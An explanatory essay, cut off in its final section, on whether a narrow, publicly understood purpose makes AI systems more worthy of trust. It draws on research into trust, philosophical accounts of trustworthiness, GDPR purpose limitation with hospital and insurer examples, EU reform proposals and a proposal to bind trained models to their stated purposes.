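# Does a narrow, publicly understood purpose make AI systems worthy of trust?

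## What justified trust in a bounded system would require

Trust in artificial intelligence (AI) is a person's willingness to depend on an AI system when its mistakes could harm that person. Psychologists, philosophers, computer scientists and lawyers study it because people lose out both when they refuse a system that works and when they rely on one that does not. Many people expect a system with one known job to deserve more trust than a system that anyone can use for anything. That expectation has shaped data protection law, the approval of medical devices and the design of software. Whether it is correct depends partly on facts about particular systems and partly on what trust is.

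A clinic might own a program that checks photographs taken by a nurse for signs of one eye disease and does nothing else. One of the clinic's patients might also have an assistant on her phone, built on a general-purpose model (an AI model able to do a wide range of tasks). It reads her mail, spends her money and answers anything she asks. *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that organises a birthday party and pays for the venue from the user's bank account. The assistant is useful because the user does not have to spell out each step in advance, but this also gives it more ways to cause an accident or depart from what the user wanted.

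The patient can probably say in one sentence what the eye program is for, but would struggle to do so for the assistant. That difference alone may not give her better reason to trust the eye program.

### Trust and its causes

In psychology, trust usually means a person's willingness to be vulnerable to a system's actions because they expect it to do a particular thing. Trustworthiness is the system's ability to do what people trust it to do, whether or not anyone believes in it. Trust is justified when it is caused by the system's trustworthiness and would change if that trustworthiness changed.

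*Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026), a review of the psychological research, distinguishes actual trustworthiness from perceived trustworthiness. Engineers can make a system safe and reliable, but they cannot program people's trust in it, because people infer trustworthiness from whatever cues they have. Some of these cues have little to do with how well the system works, and cues that ought to matter may not. Studies disagree, for instance, on whether people trust a system more when they can inspect its reasoning. The review also warns that developers could use badges and certificates for "trustworthy" AI to win trust their products have not earned. A notice that a system does only one thing is a similar cue, and is about as easy to issue.

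In a cross-cultural study that Everett and colleagues describe, people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but they shifted their own judgements about equally after advice from either. Questionnaire answers about trust are therefore weak evidence of whether someone will rely on a system.

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, offer a precise account of how trust and trustworthiness should connect. On their view people never simply trust an AI model; they trust it to keep a "contract". The word covers any behaviour that a person expects of the model, whether someone wrote it down or the person merely assumed it: that the model classifies images correctly, say, or that it does not discriminate by race. The definitions then run as follows, for a person H, a model M and a contract C:

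- M is trustworthy with respect to C if it is capable of keeping C.
- H trusts M with C if H believes M is trustworthy in this sense and accepts vulnerability to M's actions. If H sees no risk, there is no trust.
- H's trust is warranted (their term for justified) if M's trustworthiness causes it. This holds if someone could, at least in theory, alter M's ability to keep C and thereby alter H's trust.

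Their example is a model with a polished interface. Good interfaces and good models often occur together because a large budget tends to produce both. But a user who trusts the model because of its interface would go on trusting it if the predictions got worse. That trust is unwarranted even when the model happens to be excellent, in which case the user avoids disappointment only by luck.

A narrow purpose could work in this way. Perhaps the makers of single-purpose systems test them more thoroughly, so a narrow label and good performance tend to go together. Even then, a patient who trusts the eye program because of its label would be relying on something that would remain if the program stopped performing well.

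Manzini and colleagues use "justified" more loosely, for trust that is well founded given the evidence a person has. They grant that what ultimately matters is whether the system is trustworthy, but point out that people can judge this only from their evidence. A patient who is deceived by a convincing but forged test report has justified trust in this looser sense, but not in the stricter causal sense, because her trust has no connection with what the program can do. The causal sense suits the question of limits better, because the suspicion about a narrow purpose is that it might reassure people without affecting anything else.

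Another example in Jacovi and colleagues shows how a boundary might help even if it doesn't change the model. A classifier is right half the time, no better than chance, but an explanation reveals that it is mostly right about some types of case and mostly wrong about others. Users can then trust it on the cases where it does well, even though its overall accuracy hasn't changed. Limiting the classifier to those cases would do the same for people who never read the explanation, provided the limit was drawn where the model's competence actually ends.

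### Taking away the limit and keeping the label

Jacovi and colleagues describe an experiment based on the causal definition. Researchers first measure how much people trust the system. They then change its real trustworthiness, by handicapping it, improving its predictions or replacing it with an oracle that is always right, and measure trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of the trust was warranted.

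For a bounded system, the middle step can be to remove the limit and keep the label. Suppose the clinic starts searching its eye photographs for signs of other illnesses and selling the results to insurers, while its sign still reads "eye screening only". If patients trust the program as much as before, their trust came from the sign. The reverse test, keeping the limit but taking down the sign, would show whether trust falls even though the system hasn't changed.

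The most important of three complications in interpreting the results is that a bounded system usually comes with two contracts, one to do the job well and one to do nothing else. In the insurance example, the program may grade eyes as accurately as ever, so a patient who trusted it only to grade correctly has no reason to change her mind, but a patient who trusted the clinic to use her photograph for nothing else does. Jacovi and colleagues insist that any discussion of trust make its contract explicit. This is especially important for bounded systems, because "I trust the eye program" could refer to either contract.

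People also cannot react to a change they cannot notice. A fair version of the experiment would give participants the information they would normally get, such as inspection reports, access records or news stories. If their trust still does not change, the fault may lie in those sources rather than in the participants' judgement.

The participants also need to have something at stake. Jacovi and colleagues argue that asking people whether they trust a model with a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness. They examined ERASER, a collection of language tasks that researchers use to study explanations of AI decisions, and looked for tasks that were laborious enough for people to depend on the machine and serious enough for an error to matter. Only two or three qualified, including reading a report of a clinical trial to determine whether a treatment had an effect.

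### Commitments, functions and obligations

Philosophers also have reasons to tie trust to particular undertakings. Katherine Hawley, in *How to be trustworthy* (2019), argues that trustworthiness consists in avoiding unfulfilled commitments. People can fall short by failing to do what they have taken on or by taking on what they cannot do. Hawley (2015), in *Featured Philosop-her*, a post for a philosophy blog, describes the "terribly nice person" who cannot refuse a request and so misses deadlines or does slapdash work. This person's motives are fine, but they have committed to more than they can do well.

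This lends some support to the intuition about narrow systems. A company that offers an assistant for any request has made something like the over-committer's mistake, unless the assistant can handle them all. The maker of the eye program has promised less and may be able to deliver all of it. But Hawley also describes the opposite vice of staying blameless by hedging every offer and volunteering for nothing. A system with tight enough limits might keep all its commitments and still not be very useful.

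Hawley also notes that some behaviour calls for neither trust nor distrust. If a colleague who never agreed to remind you of a meeting fails to do so, you may be annoyed, but the colleague has not been untrustworthy. A patient who assumes that the eye program would have caught some other disease is likewise expecting something it was never meant to do. A publicly understood purpose can prevent such mistaken expectations without any improvement in the program.

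Machines do not make promises, so their commitments need another source. Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, argue that this source is function. Because a heart has the function of pumping blood, there are facts about how it should work, and we can say so without crediting it with a mind. It should beat within a certain range and, when connected to the vessels in the normal way, move the blood around. AI systems have functions too, and on this account an AI system is more trustworthy the more strongly it is disposed to fulfil its function in the way that people designed or selected it to. This obligation applies only in normal conditions, so a satellite navigator that is never installed in a car does not violate it by failing to guide anyone.

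Because of the words "or selected", a developer cannot make a poor system trustworthy just by declaring a purpose narrow enough to exclude its failures. A tumour detector whose designers left out the most common tumours would match its design perfectly but still fail to do what hospitals keep tumour detectors for.

The account also has the uncomfortable consequence, criticized by its opponents, that a system can be trustworthy while doing harm. YouTube's recommender system, whose function is to keep people watching, might do that very well while spreading conspiracy theories. Kelp and Simion accept that such a system would be trustworthy at keeping people watching, and they add that a gang member who promptly carries out a killing on the boss's orders is, in that respect, a trustworthy gang member. In their view, moral rules determine whether people should use or modify the recommender, but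 not how trustworthy it is. One critic, Rune Nyrup, would instead derive a system's obligations from the norms that ought to govern the social practice it takes part in. Kelp and Simion reply that this would extend moral duties to factory machinery. Whichever side is right about the word "trustworthy", a narrow purpose can be harmful. A system built only to pick out protesters in a crowd could have a clear, public limit and stay within it, but the people in the crowd would have no reason to welcome it.

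### The objection that machines can only be relied on

Some philosophers object to speaking of trust in AI at all. Their standard argument, which Everett and colleagues summarise, is that genuine trust requires a trustee that can act from goodwill or respond to commitments. On this view, AI systems can do neither, so people can rely on them, as they rely on a chair, but cannot trust them. Philosophers usually mark the difference by betrayal, which is possible when a friend lets you down but not when a chair collapses. Song (2023), in *Network of AI and trustworthy*, concludes that the technology has to be reliable and the people and institutions around it have to be trustworthy.

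Kelp and Simion answer with an example from Hawley. Your colleague John brings extra sandwiches to work every day. You may predict that he will bring them tomorrow, and feel disappointed if he does not, but he has no obligation to bring them. On this reading, reliance involves predictions, while trust involves expectations about what someone or something ought to do. Functions support such expectations, so AI systems can be objects of trust. Manzini and colleagues add that complex AI systems often lack the law-like regularity that "reliance" implies, which leaves users with the uncertainty typical of trust. Participants in a study that Everett and colleagues cite found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but odd to say "I trust the moon".

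None of this proves that an AI system can betray anyone, and the sandwich case will not persuade a philosopher who thinks that norms without a will behind them are not enough for trust. That disagreement matters less for bounded systems, because both sides require the machine to work and the people in charge of it to behave. Keeping the contract to do nothing else is mostly up to people, since the clinic, not the eye program, would decide to sell photographs to insurers. However, Jacovi and colleagues restrict their causal definition to trust in the model and consider it ill-defined for trust in developers, so applying their test to an operator's promises goes beyond what they claim for it.

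### Why knowing a purpose encourages trust

Research on older automation, such as autopilots and industrial control systems, had already treated purpose as a separate basis for trust. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, identify three kinds of information on which people base trust in a machine. Performance is what the machine does and how reliably. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as intended. In trust between people, the counterpart of purpose is benevolence, the belief that the other party means you well. Automation has no intentions of its own, but it embodies its designers' intentions, and operators who know those intentions will tend to trust the machine to achieve them.

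People who know what a machine is for may also infer how it must work, and from that how well it will perform. These inferences are useful when they are right, but they also explain how a declared purpose could raise trust in a system's accuracy without any evidence of accuracy. Lee and See caution that trust resting on a single basis tends to be fragile. They regard trust as most appropriate when it is specific, meaning that it tracks the capabilities of a machine's particular functions rather than the machine as a whole. A single-purpose system has an advantage here, because a person with only one function to judge can hardly confuse what the system does well with what it does badly. Everett and colleagues think researchers should ask, "Trust which AI to do what?", and a narrow purpose answers the "to do what" part.

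### Declared, enforced and legible limits

So far "limit" has covered several things that need separate names. A declared purpose is what a developer, operator or authority says a system or dataset is for. An enforced limit is a restriction that holds regardless of what the system or its operator would otherwise do, because technology or law makes crossing it difficult or punishable. A limit is legible if outsiders can find it, understand it and check it. Any of these can occur without the other two.

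A purpose can be declared without being enforced or legible. A city might put up a notice that its cameras only count traffic, while any employee can open the recordings and no outsider can learn who has done so. A limit can also be enforced without being disclosed. Engineers at a software company might block an assistant from making payments above a certain sum and never tell anyone, so customers don't know the limit protects them. More rarely, a limit is legible but neither declared nor enforced. If a volunteer runs an image-sorting program on a public server, with the code and a record of every job open to view, anyone can confirm that it only sorts photographs of birds, although the volunteer never said so and could change it tomorrow.

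On the contract account, the declaration tells people what the contract is, enforcement makes the system and its operator likely to keep it, and legibility allows people's beliefs to depend on whether it is kept. Without legibility, trust in the limit can be correct only by coincidence. *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence* (Purves, Sturm and Madock, 2024) includes a similar requirement in its account of trustworthiness, which covers only systems that help decide whether someone qualifies for a benefit or a burden. It argues that such a system must be competent at its task, responsive to the morally important facts of the decision, and accompanied by public evidence of both.

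Checking an AI system once may not be enough, because developers retrain systems and keep the same name. Ferrario (2025) proposes in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* that a system remains the same system through such changes only if it performs the same technical function, is judged by the same criteria of trustworthiness and meets them to a compatible degree. If an update makes the eye program markedly worse, then on this view the clinic has a new system with the old name, and last year's test results are for the previous system.

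### Four questions for each case

A limit might make a system more worthy of trust for four main reasons. Testers can cover a larger share of the situations that a narrow system will meet. A system with less access can do less damage when it fails. A clear boundary makes it easier to notice when someone crosses it. And a stated use makes it easier to decide who is responsible for a failure, since the developer is responsible for the use it specified and anyone who departs from that use is responsible for the departure.

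Each reason depends on facts that vary from one system to another, so the same four questions apply to every case.

Whether the limit is real depends on whether anything stops the operator, the user or the system from exceeding it, and on how difficult it would be for them to do so. Declaring a limit is not enough to establish that it is real.

The limit may improve what the system does by making it more accurate or less dangerous, or it may only reduce the range of things the system gets wrong.

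For trust in a bounded system to be justified, outsiders need a way to check whether its limit still holds, and someone must have both the access and the motive to check.

Experiments that vary a system's limit and its label separately would most directly show whether people's trust depends on the limit. Surveys can show that people trust narrow systems more, but the label alone could produce that result.

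## Purpose limitation in European data protection law

Purpose limitation prohibits an organisation that collects personal data for a stated purpose from using the data in ways incompatible with that purpose. The rule affects AI because developers train many systems on personal data, and systems usually process more of it when in use. Lawmakers have tried for half a century to hold organisations to their stated purposes, so there is more experience with this rule than with most newer schemes for AI.

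### From the 1973 principles to the GDPR

In the early 1970s, American officials worried that computers would let government agencies merge files that had been kept separate. A committee advising the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare responded in *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens* (1973) with five principles of fair information practice. One was that people must be able to stop an organisation that obtained information about them for one purpose from using it for another without their consent.

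The OECD, an association of mostly wealthy democracies, softened the 1973 principle in its 1980 privacy guidelines. The principle had let the person concerned decide whether their data could be used for a new purpose. The guidelines required organisations to specify their purposes no later than the time of collection, but let them decide on their own to use the data for other purposes that were "not incompatible" with the original ones. European law still works this way.

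Germany's Federal Constitutional Court grounded the rule in the constitution in 1983, when it struck down the part of a census law that would have let local authorities use people's answers to correct their registers of residents. It reasoned that, because of computers, no piece of data could be considered trivial in itself, since its significance depends on what others can link it to and what they want it for. Legislators who compel people to hand over data must therefore define the purpose precisely, and the state may not stockpile identifiable data for purposes it has yet to decide.

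The European Union adopted purpose limitation in a 1995 directive and kept it in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. An organisation that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### The wording of the rule

Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR allows organisations to collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes". It also forbids further processing that is incompatible with those purposes.

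According to the French data protection authority, the CNIL, a purpose is specified if the organisation has defined it by the time the project starts. The definition also has to be detailed enough to show which uses it covers. In a 2013 opinion on purpose limitation, the EU's data protection authorities gave "improving users' experience", "marketing purposes" and "future research" as examples that are usually too vague.

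"Explicit" means that other people can know and understand the purpose. *Generative AI second call for evidence*, a consultation paper on this subject from the ICO, the British regulator, asks organisations to be clear about the purpose both in internal documents and with the people whose data they use. If a hospital records its purpose in a project plan that patients never see, it has specified the purpose without making it explicit.

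Regulators differ slightly on what "legitimate" means. The CNIL says the purpose must fit the organisation's tasks. The ICO says there must be a lawful basis, such as consent or a contract, and the purpose must not breach other laws, including copyright and contract law. A school that openly collected pupils' medical records to sell them would have a specified and explicit purpose, but not a legitimate one.

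The ban on incompatible processing still lets an organisation adopt a new purpose, as long as the new one isn't incompatible with the old. Funta and Kohlenz (2026), in *Purpose limitation and machine learning under the GDPR*, describe two steps. The organisation first asks whether it is pursuing a different purpose and, if so, whether the two are compatible. A change of technology alone does not count as a change of purpose. A shop that replaces its delivery-planning spreadsheet with a better program is using the data for the same purpose. But if the shop uses its delivery addresses to train a system for recommending products, it has a new purpose, even though the addresses are the same.

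The GDPR presumes that reusing personal data for archiving in the public interest, scientific or historical research, or statistics is compatible with the purpose for which the data were collected. Organisations that rely on this presumption must still apply safeguards, such as removing names where the research does not need them.

The stated purpose also determines how several other rules apply. An organisation may collect only the data its purpose requires, may keep them only as long as the purpose lasts, and must tell people what that purpose is. The CNIL's guidance implies that without a stated purpose, a regulator could not tell whether a hospital holds too much data or has kept them too long.

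### A hospital's scans and the compatibility test

Suppose a hospital takes chest scans to diagnose and treat its patients. Years later it wants to use the scans to train a triage model, which would sort new scans so that radiologists see the urgent ones first. Once the model works, an insurer offers to pay the hospital for risk scores on its patients.

Both plans involve a new purpose. Building a tool for future patients differs from treating a current one, and pricing insurance has little to do with either. If the patients consent to the new use, or a suitable law provides for it, the hospital can go ahead without testing compatibility. Otherwise, Article 6(4) of the GDPR lists five factors for it to consider. The list is open-ended, and the factors have no set weights.

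The first factor in the test is any link between the old purpose and the new one. Triage is close to treatment, since the same department would use the model for the same kind of work. The EU's Court of Justice considered an even closer link in 2022, in a case about Digi, a Hungarian internet provider that had copied customer data into a test database after a server fault. The court held that testing and repairing a customer database could be compatible with the original purpose of serving those customers. But Digi broke the separate rule on storage by keeping the copy after it finished the tests. The insurer's plan is linked to treatment only in that it concerns the same people's health.

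The context of collection matters too, especially the relationship between the organisation and the people concerned. Patients give a hospital their scans in confidence, often when they are in no position to refuse. They might expect the hospital to learn from its own cases, but they would be less likely to expect it to send their records to a technology company, and less likely still to an insurer. In 2017 the ICO criticised the Royal Free hospital trust in London for giving the AI company DeepMind about 1.6 million patients' records to test an app for detecting kidney injury, because patients would not reasonably have expected their records to be used this way.

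The nature of the data counts equally against the triage and insurance plans, because both use the same scans. Health data are one of the GDPR's "special categories", which receive extra protection, so the hospital needs stronger arguments on the other factors for either plan.

The two uses carry very different risks for the patients. A triage model makes no decisions about the people whose old scans trained it, so the main danger to them is that someone might extract their data from the model. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, accepts in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that this can happen. Under the insurer's plan, the insurer could charge a patient a higher premium or refuse to cover them because of a scan taken to treat a cough.

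Finally, the hospital must consider safeguards, such as removing names from the scans, training the model on its own computers and testing whether the model reveals individual images. Few of these measures would help with the insurer, which needs to know whose score it is buying.

On these facts, the training is probably compatible and the sale of scores is not. A regulator could disagree about the training, particularly if an outside company carried it out. For the training to be lawful, the hospital also needs one of the GDPR's exceptions to the general ban on processing health data.

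The hospital might sell the insurer the trained model instead, for use on the insurer's own customers. If nobody can realistically extract the old patients' data from the model, the EDPB regards it as anonymous, and running it no longer counts as processing those patients' data. The Board also says that unlawful training should not affect the later operation of a model that the developer has since anonymised. The insurer would need a lawful basis for processing its own customers' data, but the purpose for which the hospital took the scans would no longer restrict how the insurer uses the model. Some scholars want to close this gap by attaching purposes to models themselves.

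For health data, EU legislators have also decided some of these questions in advance. The European Health Data Space Regulation of 2025 lists training algorithms as a permitted further use of health records and forbids using those records to set insurance terms. Most of its rules on further use will apply from March 2029. An outright ban on a named use leaves the hospital much less room for interpretation than a test with five unweighted factors.

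### General-purpose models

Unlike the hospital, the developer of a general-purpose model may not know what its model is for. The ICO notes that a company could use one language model to answer customers' emails, draft contracts, or build an assistant that does both. The developer often trains the model before anyone has chosen between these uses, and people may have written the web pages or forum posts in the training data years earlier. Funta and Kohlenz doubt that "machine learning" can be a purpose, since it names a method and doesn't let people foresee what will happen to their data.

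The CNIL has given the most definite answer of any European regulator. If a developer builds a system for one known use, the purpose of training follows from that use. Its example is an organisation that collects photographs of trains with passengers aboard to train an algorithm that measures crowding. If the use is unknown, the developer must state the type of system and its reasonably foreseeable capabilities. "Development of a generative AI model" is therefore not specific enough, but the CNIL accepts the development of a large language model that can answer questions, write text and computer code, translate, summarise, correct and classify text, and analyse sentiment.

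This description seems to exclude little that a company would want from a language model. A capability list can be informative in other cases. For example, people might object if they learn that a voice model will be able to identify speakers and estimate their age. The CNIL also recommends that developers name the riskiest capabilities they foresee and the functions that their design rules out. A vision system might recognise only a fixed list of objects, for instance, or work too slowly for live surveillance. Following this advice would connect the declared purpose to a technical limit that someone could test, but it is good practice and not a requirement.

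The ICO instead treats collecting data from the web, developing a model and developing an application as stages with separate purposes, which the organisation should document separately. It accepts that the earlier purposes are harder to define, but still expects developers to consider what the model could do and where others might use it. A developer that wants to train a second model on old data must check whether this is compatible with the original purpose, and the ICO regards people's reasonable expectations as a key factor. The check is easier for developers that deal with those people directly. Others may have to rely on public information campaigns and measures such as anonymisation. The ICO kept this position when it reported on the consultation in December 2024, but Parliament has since amended the British compatibility rules.

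The EDPB's opinion addresses much of this only indirectly. The Irish regulator had asked when a model counts as anonymous, when developers can rely on "legitimate interest" (a lawful basis that requires no consent), and what follows from unlawful training. The opinion expressly excludes the compatibility of purposes from its analysis, leaving national authorities to assess it. Whether development and deployment have separate purposes also depends on the case. Purpose still matters in the test for legitimate interest, because the developer must articulate its interest "clearly and precisely". But the Board's example of an acceptable interest, developing a conversational agent to assist users, is not very narrow.

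A developer in France can therefore look up how to state a system's purpose, but the EDPB has given no common answer on whether reusing data such as old forum posts to train a language model is compatible with the reason people posted them.

### The proposed amendments

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR on 19 November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under the current text, further processing for scientific research is not "incompatible" with the original purpose. The law firm William Fry's *Insights from the EU Digital Omnibus Package* explains that the proposal would make research automatically compatible and add the GDPR's first definition of scientific research. An organisation doing research would not have to consider the Article 6(4) factors.

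The effect depends on what counts as research. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objects that the definition could let companies develop and optimise commercial AI under rules meant for public-interest science. The law firm Stevens & Bolton reports that the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, supported a single definition in their joint opinion of February 2026 but wanted a more precise one.

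National governments then worked on the text in the Council of the EU. The Council's draft of 22 June, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), keeps the automatic compatibility. Research would have to be autonomous and independent, follow a systematic method and ethical standards, and produce verifiable results. Private companies could carry out such research and use the results commercially. Each organisation would assess whether its own project qualified and would have to substantiate that assessment.

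Under this draft, the hospital could skip the five factors if its triage project met the definition of research. A project that only fitted a known method to the hospital's own scans might not meet it. Selling risk scores would not be research, but an insurer could fund an independent study of how well scans predict illness, publish the results and then use them in its business. EDRi is concerned about cases like this. The draft would also excuse an organisation from informing each person about research on data it already holds if doing so would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. The organisation would still have to take protective measures, such as publishing the information, but patients would have to look for the new purpose themselves.

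The Commission had also proposed a separate article on personal data in AI development. The Council of the EU's presidency, which chairs the negotiations, dropped it. The presidency's note, *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), explains that the article's safeguards largely repeated existing duties and that several governments wanted the GDPR to stay technology-neutral. Instead, a recital in the June draft says that AI development may count as a legitimate interest where appropriate. The draft also has a new exception for sensitive data that end up in training sets by accident, but this wouldn't help the hospital, which needs its patients' health data to train the model.

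Governments were due to agree on a position in June, but Germany and seven other member states asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus*, an update from the industry association AAVIT. The Council settled its position on 21 October 2026. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. The position keeps the existing definition of personal data and would allow AI training on the basis of legitimate interest, with a right to object. The privacy group noyb's *Ranking* covers more than 1,000 amendments that members of Parliament have tabled on data protection and online privacy. Parliament expects to agree its own position in February 2027, and negotiations between the institutions can start only after that, so in December 2026 the existing Article 5(1)(b) still applies.

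### Enforcement and compliance

Some of the clearest enforcement decisions on purpose limitation concern small and fairly obvious breaches. In May 2019 Belgium's data protection authority issued its first GDPR fine, of €2,000, to a mayor. Residents had emailed the mayor, through their architect, about a planning matter. Just before the 2018 local elections, the mayor used their email addresses to send them a campaign message. The residents could see that this wasn't why the mayor had their addresses, and they did not have to show that the message had harmed them.

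In a much larger case, the Dutch data protection authority fined the country's tax administration €3.7 million in April 2022 for several violations. The tax administration had kept a blacklist of about 270,000 people whom it connected with possible fraud, often without good grounds, and being on the list could have serious consequences. Of the fine, €750,000 was for failing to specify the list's purpose in advance.

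Purpose has often been a secondary issue in cases about online advertising. When Ireland's regulator fined Meta €390 million in January 2023 over personalised advertising on Facebook and Instagram, the central question was whether the company had a valid legal basis. The regulator also found that Meta had not made clear to users which processing served which purposes.

Decisions like these show that authorities can enforce the rule, but not how often organisations follow it when nobody has complained. *Consistency Analysis of Data-Usage Purposes in Mobile Apps* (Bui, Yao and colleagues, 2021) tried to measure something close to this. It used a program to compare the purposes stated in the privacy policies of about 23,000 Android apps with purposes inferred from the data the apps sent over the internet. The program found contradictory statements in 18% of the policies, and data flows inconsistent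 with the policy in about 70% of the apps. These figures suggest that a stated purpose is a poor guide to what many apps do. They are not a rate of GDPR violations, because some of the apps were not subject to European law and the program will sometimes infer the wrong purpose.

The evidence that the GDPR as a whole has changed conduct is better. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) found that two years after the GDPR took effect, European firms stored 26% less data in the cloud than comparable American firms. Purpose limitation may have contributed, since companies are supposed to delete data they have no reason to keep, but the study can't separate its effect from that of compliance costs or the fear of fines in general.

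The GDPR has also changed organisations' privacy policies. *The Privacy Policy Landscape After the GDPR* (Linden et al., 2020) compared over 6,000 policies from before and after the law. The later versions covered more practices and were somewhat more specific on average. They were also much longer, and some covered more topics only by describing them more vaguely.

### Whether people read the stated purpose

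Few people read privacy statements closely enough to notice such differences. In a 2019 Eurobarometer survey for the European Commission, 13% of internet users in the EU said they read them in full, 47% in part and 37% not at all.

People may read privacy policies even less than they report. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2020), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, asked 543 university students to sign up for an invented social network. About three quarters skipped the privacy policy. Those who opened it spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that would have taken roughly half an hour to read. The terms of service allowed the network to pass users' data to their employers and required users to give up their first-born child as payment, and 98% of the students missed these clauses.

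A privacy notice can reassure people who have not read it. In a 2014 Pew Research Center survey, 52% of American internet users wrongly believed that a company with a privacy policy keeps all the information it collects confidential. Their confidence came from the policy's existence, so a company could have widened the purposes listed in it without losing that confidence. Such trust is unwarranted under Jacovi and colleagues' causal account.

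Mainly regulators, journalists and campaigners understand what a stated purpose means, and other people have to rely on them to notice a breach. Even these specialists know more about what organisations say they will do with data than about what they do. Organisations have to publish their purposes, but normally only the regulator can see their records of how they use the data.

### Whether a broad purpose can bind

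Organisations write the purposes that are supposed to restrain them, and they have good reason to write them broadly. A company that collects data "to provide and improve our services" has ruled out very little. Lokke Moerel and Corien Prins argued in *Privacy for the Homo Digitalis* (2016) that purpose limitation should no longer be a separate test, because companies now combine and reuse data so routinely that the purpose at the time of collection has lost much of its meaning. They proposed asking instead, for each use, whether the organisation has a legitimate interest that outweighs the interests of the people affected.

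One reply is that stating an overly broad purpose is itself a violation. The Dutch tax administration could not defend its blacklist by saying it had never promised to limit the list to one use. The ICO adds that a developer whose stated purpose is just to develop a generative AI model will struggle to show why it needs particular data, or why its interest should outweigh other people's. Moerel and Prins's alternative also needs a purpose, because nobody can weigh an organisation's interest without knowing what the organisation wants to do. But their alternative would no longer compare that purpose with what the organisation told people at the start.

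That comparison makes some breaches easy to recognise. A court needs only the notice and the contract with the insurer to see that the hospital's sale of risk scores differs from "diagnosis and treatment". It would have to consider how insurance markets work and what patients stand to lose if it were judging whether the sale is fair.

A stated purpose also helps establish who is responsible. Under the GDPR, the "controller", who bears most of the legal duties, is whoever decides why and how to process the data. If the hospital hires a company to store its scans and the company starts training its own products on them, the company has set a new purpose and becomes a controller for that use. It can't claim that it was only following the hospital's instructions, because those covered only storage.

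These advantages shrink as the wording gets broader. If the hospital had told patients that it collected scans for "healthcare and related services", its lawyers could argue that insurance is a related service. They would probably lose, since a regulator could reject the phrase as too vague. But someone would have to complain first, and a patient who had read that notice might not be sure they had grounds to.

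## Binding trained AI models to a stated purpose

The GDPR's purpose limitation no longer applies once a dataset or trained model counts as anonymous. In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, the philosopher Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Ruschemeier propose to close this gap by attaching the purpose to the model. They circulated the paper in January 2024, before the final text of the EU's AI Act was public, and a law journal published it in 2025.

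### The gap

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's main example is a research group at a public university hospital that trains a model to predict depression and anxiety disorders from voice recordings. Psychiatric patients volunteer their recordings and medical records to help improve diagnosis. The researchers anonymise the data and train the model so that it contains no personal data either. An insurance company then buys the model and runs it on calls to its telephone hotline, or obtains the anonymised dataset and trains its own model. In a variant on their project page, a company that builds software for evaluating job interviews obtains the model.

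The GDPR does not prevent either transfer. It applies again when the insurer runs the model on a caller, since a prediction about a known person is personal data. But this gives the caller little protection. The insurer can turn away applicants who don't consent. It can also build the model into a larger program for calculating risk, so that a predicted illness raises the premium without anyone storing or seeing the prediction.

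The size of the gap depends on how many models and datasets count as anonymous. A voice is hard to anonymise, so a regulator might well find that the GDPR still covered the recordings in this example. The assumption of anonymity is easier to accept for a table of test results. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier point to UK Biobank, a research database of volunteers' health data, which shared anonymised datasets with insurers.

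Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier worry about the volunteers, who did not expect to help an insurer and may stop taking part in research if this happens. They also worry about everyone else, because a model trained on some people's voices can estimate the mental health of anyone whose voice has been recorded. The volunteers' decision to take part therefore affects the privacy of strangers. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier see merely possessing such a model as a form of power over those strangers, and they think the law should apply before anyone uses it.

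### What the proposal would require

The proposal's rule for models would let an organisation train, use or transfer a model only for the purposes for which the training data was collected. The depression model could go to another psychiatric clinic but not to an insurer, even as a component of a larger system. The rule for datasets would require anyone who wanted to train a model to establish why the data was originally collected and keep to that purpose, even if the data had since become anonymous and passed through several companies.

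Before training a model, the organisation would have to state the model's purpose, check it against the purpose of the data, and assess what else people could do with the model, including uses the organisation did not intend. Anyone who later reused the model would have to make the same checks.

If the assessment identified a high-risk use, the organisation would have to register the model with a central authority, which would list it in a public database. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would take most of the high-risk uses from the AI Act's list. They would also require registration for powerful open-source models and for models that could affect very many people, for instance through office software. They suggest that the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models, should check later uses against the registered purpose.

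A developer would need the authority's permission before publishing the weights of a registered model (the numbers needed to run a copy of it). The authority could instead require "hosted access", in which outsiders send queries to a model that stays on the developer's computers.

The EU has not adopted the proposal. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier do not settle whether a new purpose must match the old one or only be compatible with it, or how the AI Office would share the work with national authorities. When they gave a talk in June 2025, they were still developing criteria for which models to register, monitor or restrict.

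The proposal does not exempt general-purpose models, and the largest would have to be on the register. The purpose rule's effect on them is much less clear. If a company could count training a language model as its purpose for collecting web pages, the rule would forbid almost nothing. If the relevant purpose is the one for which people and websites first put the text online, hardly any language model trained on the open web would be lawful. The duty to trace data back to their original purpose suggests the stricter reading, but Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier do not explain how a developer could do this for billions of pages.

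### Intended purpose in the AI Act

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, also relies on a stated purpose, but mainly to decide how many duties come with a product. Most of these duties fall on the "provider", the organisation that develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. An organisation that uses the system in its work is a "deployer" and has fewer duties. The system's "intended purpose" is the use, including its context and conditions, that the provider describes in its instructions, advertising, sales material and technical documents.

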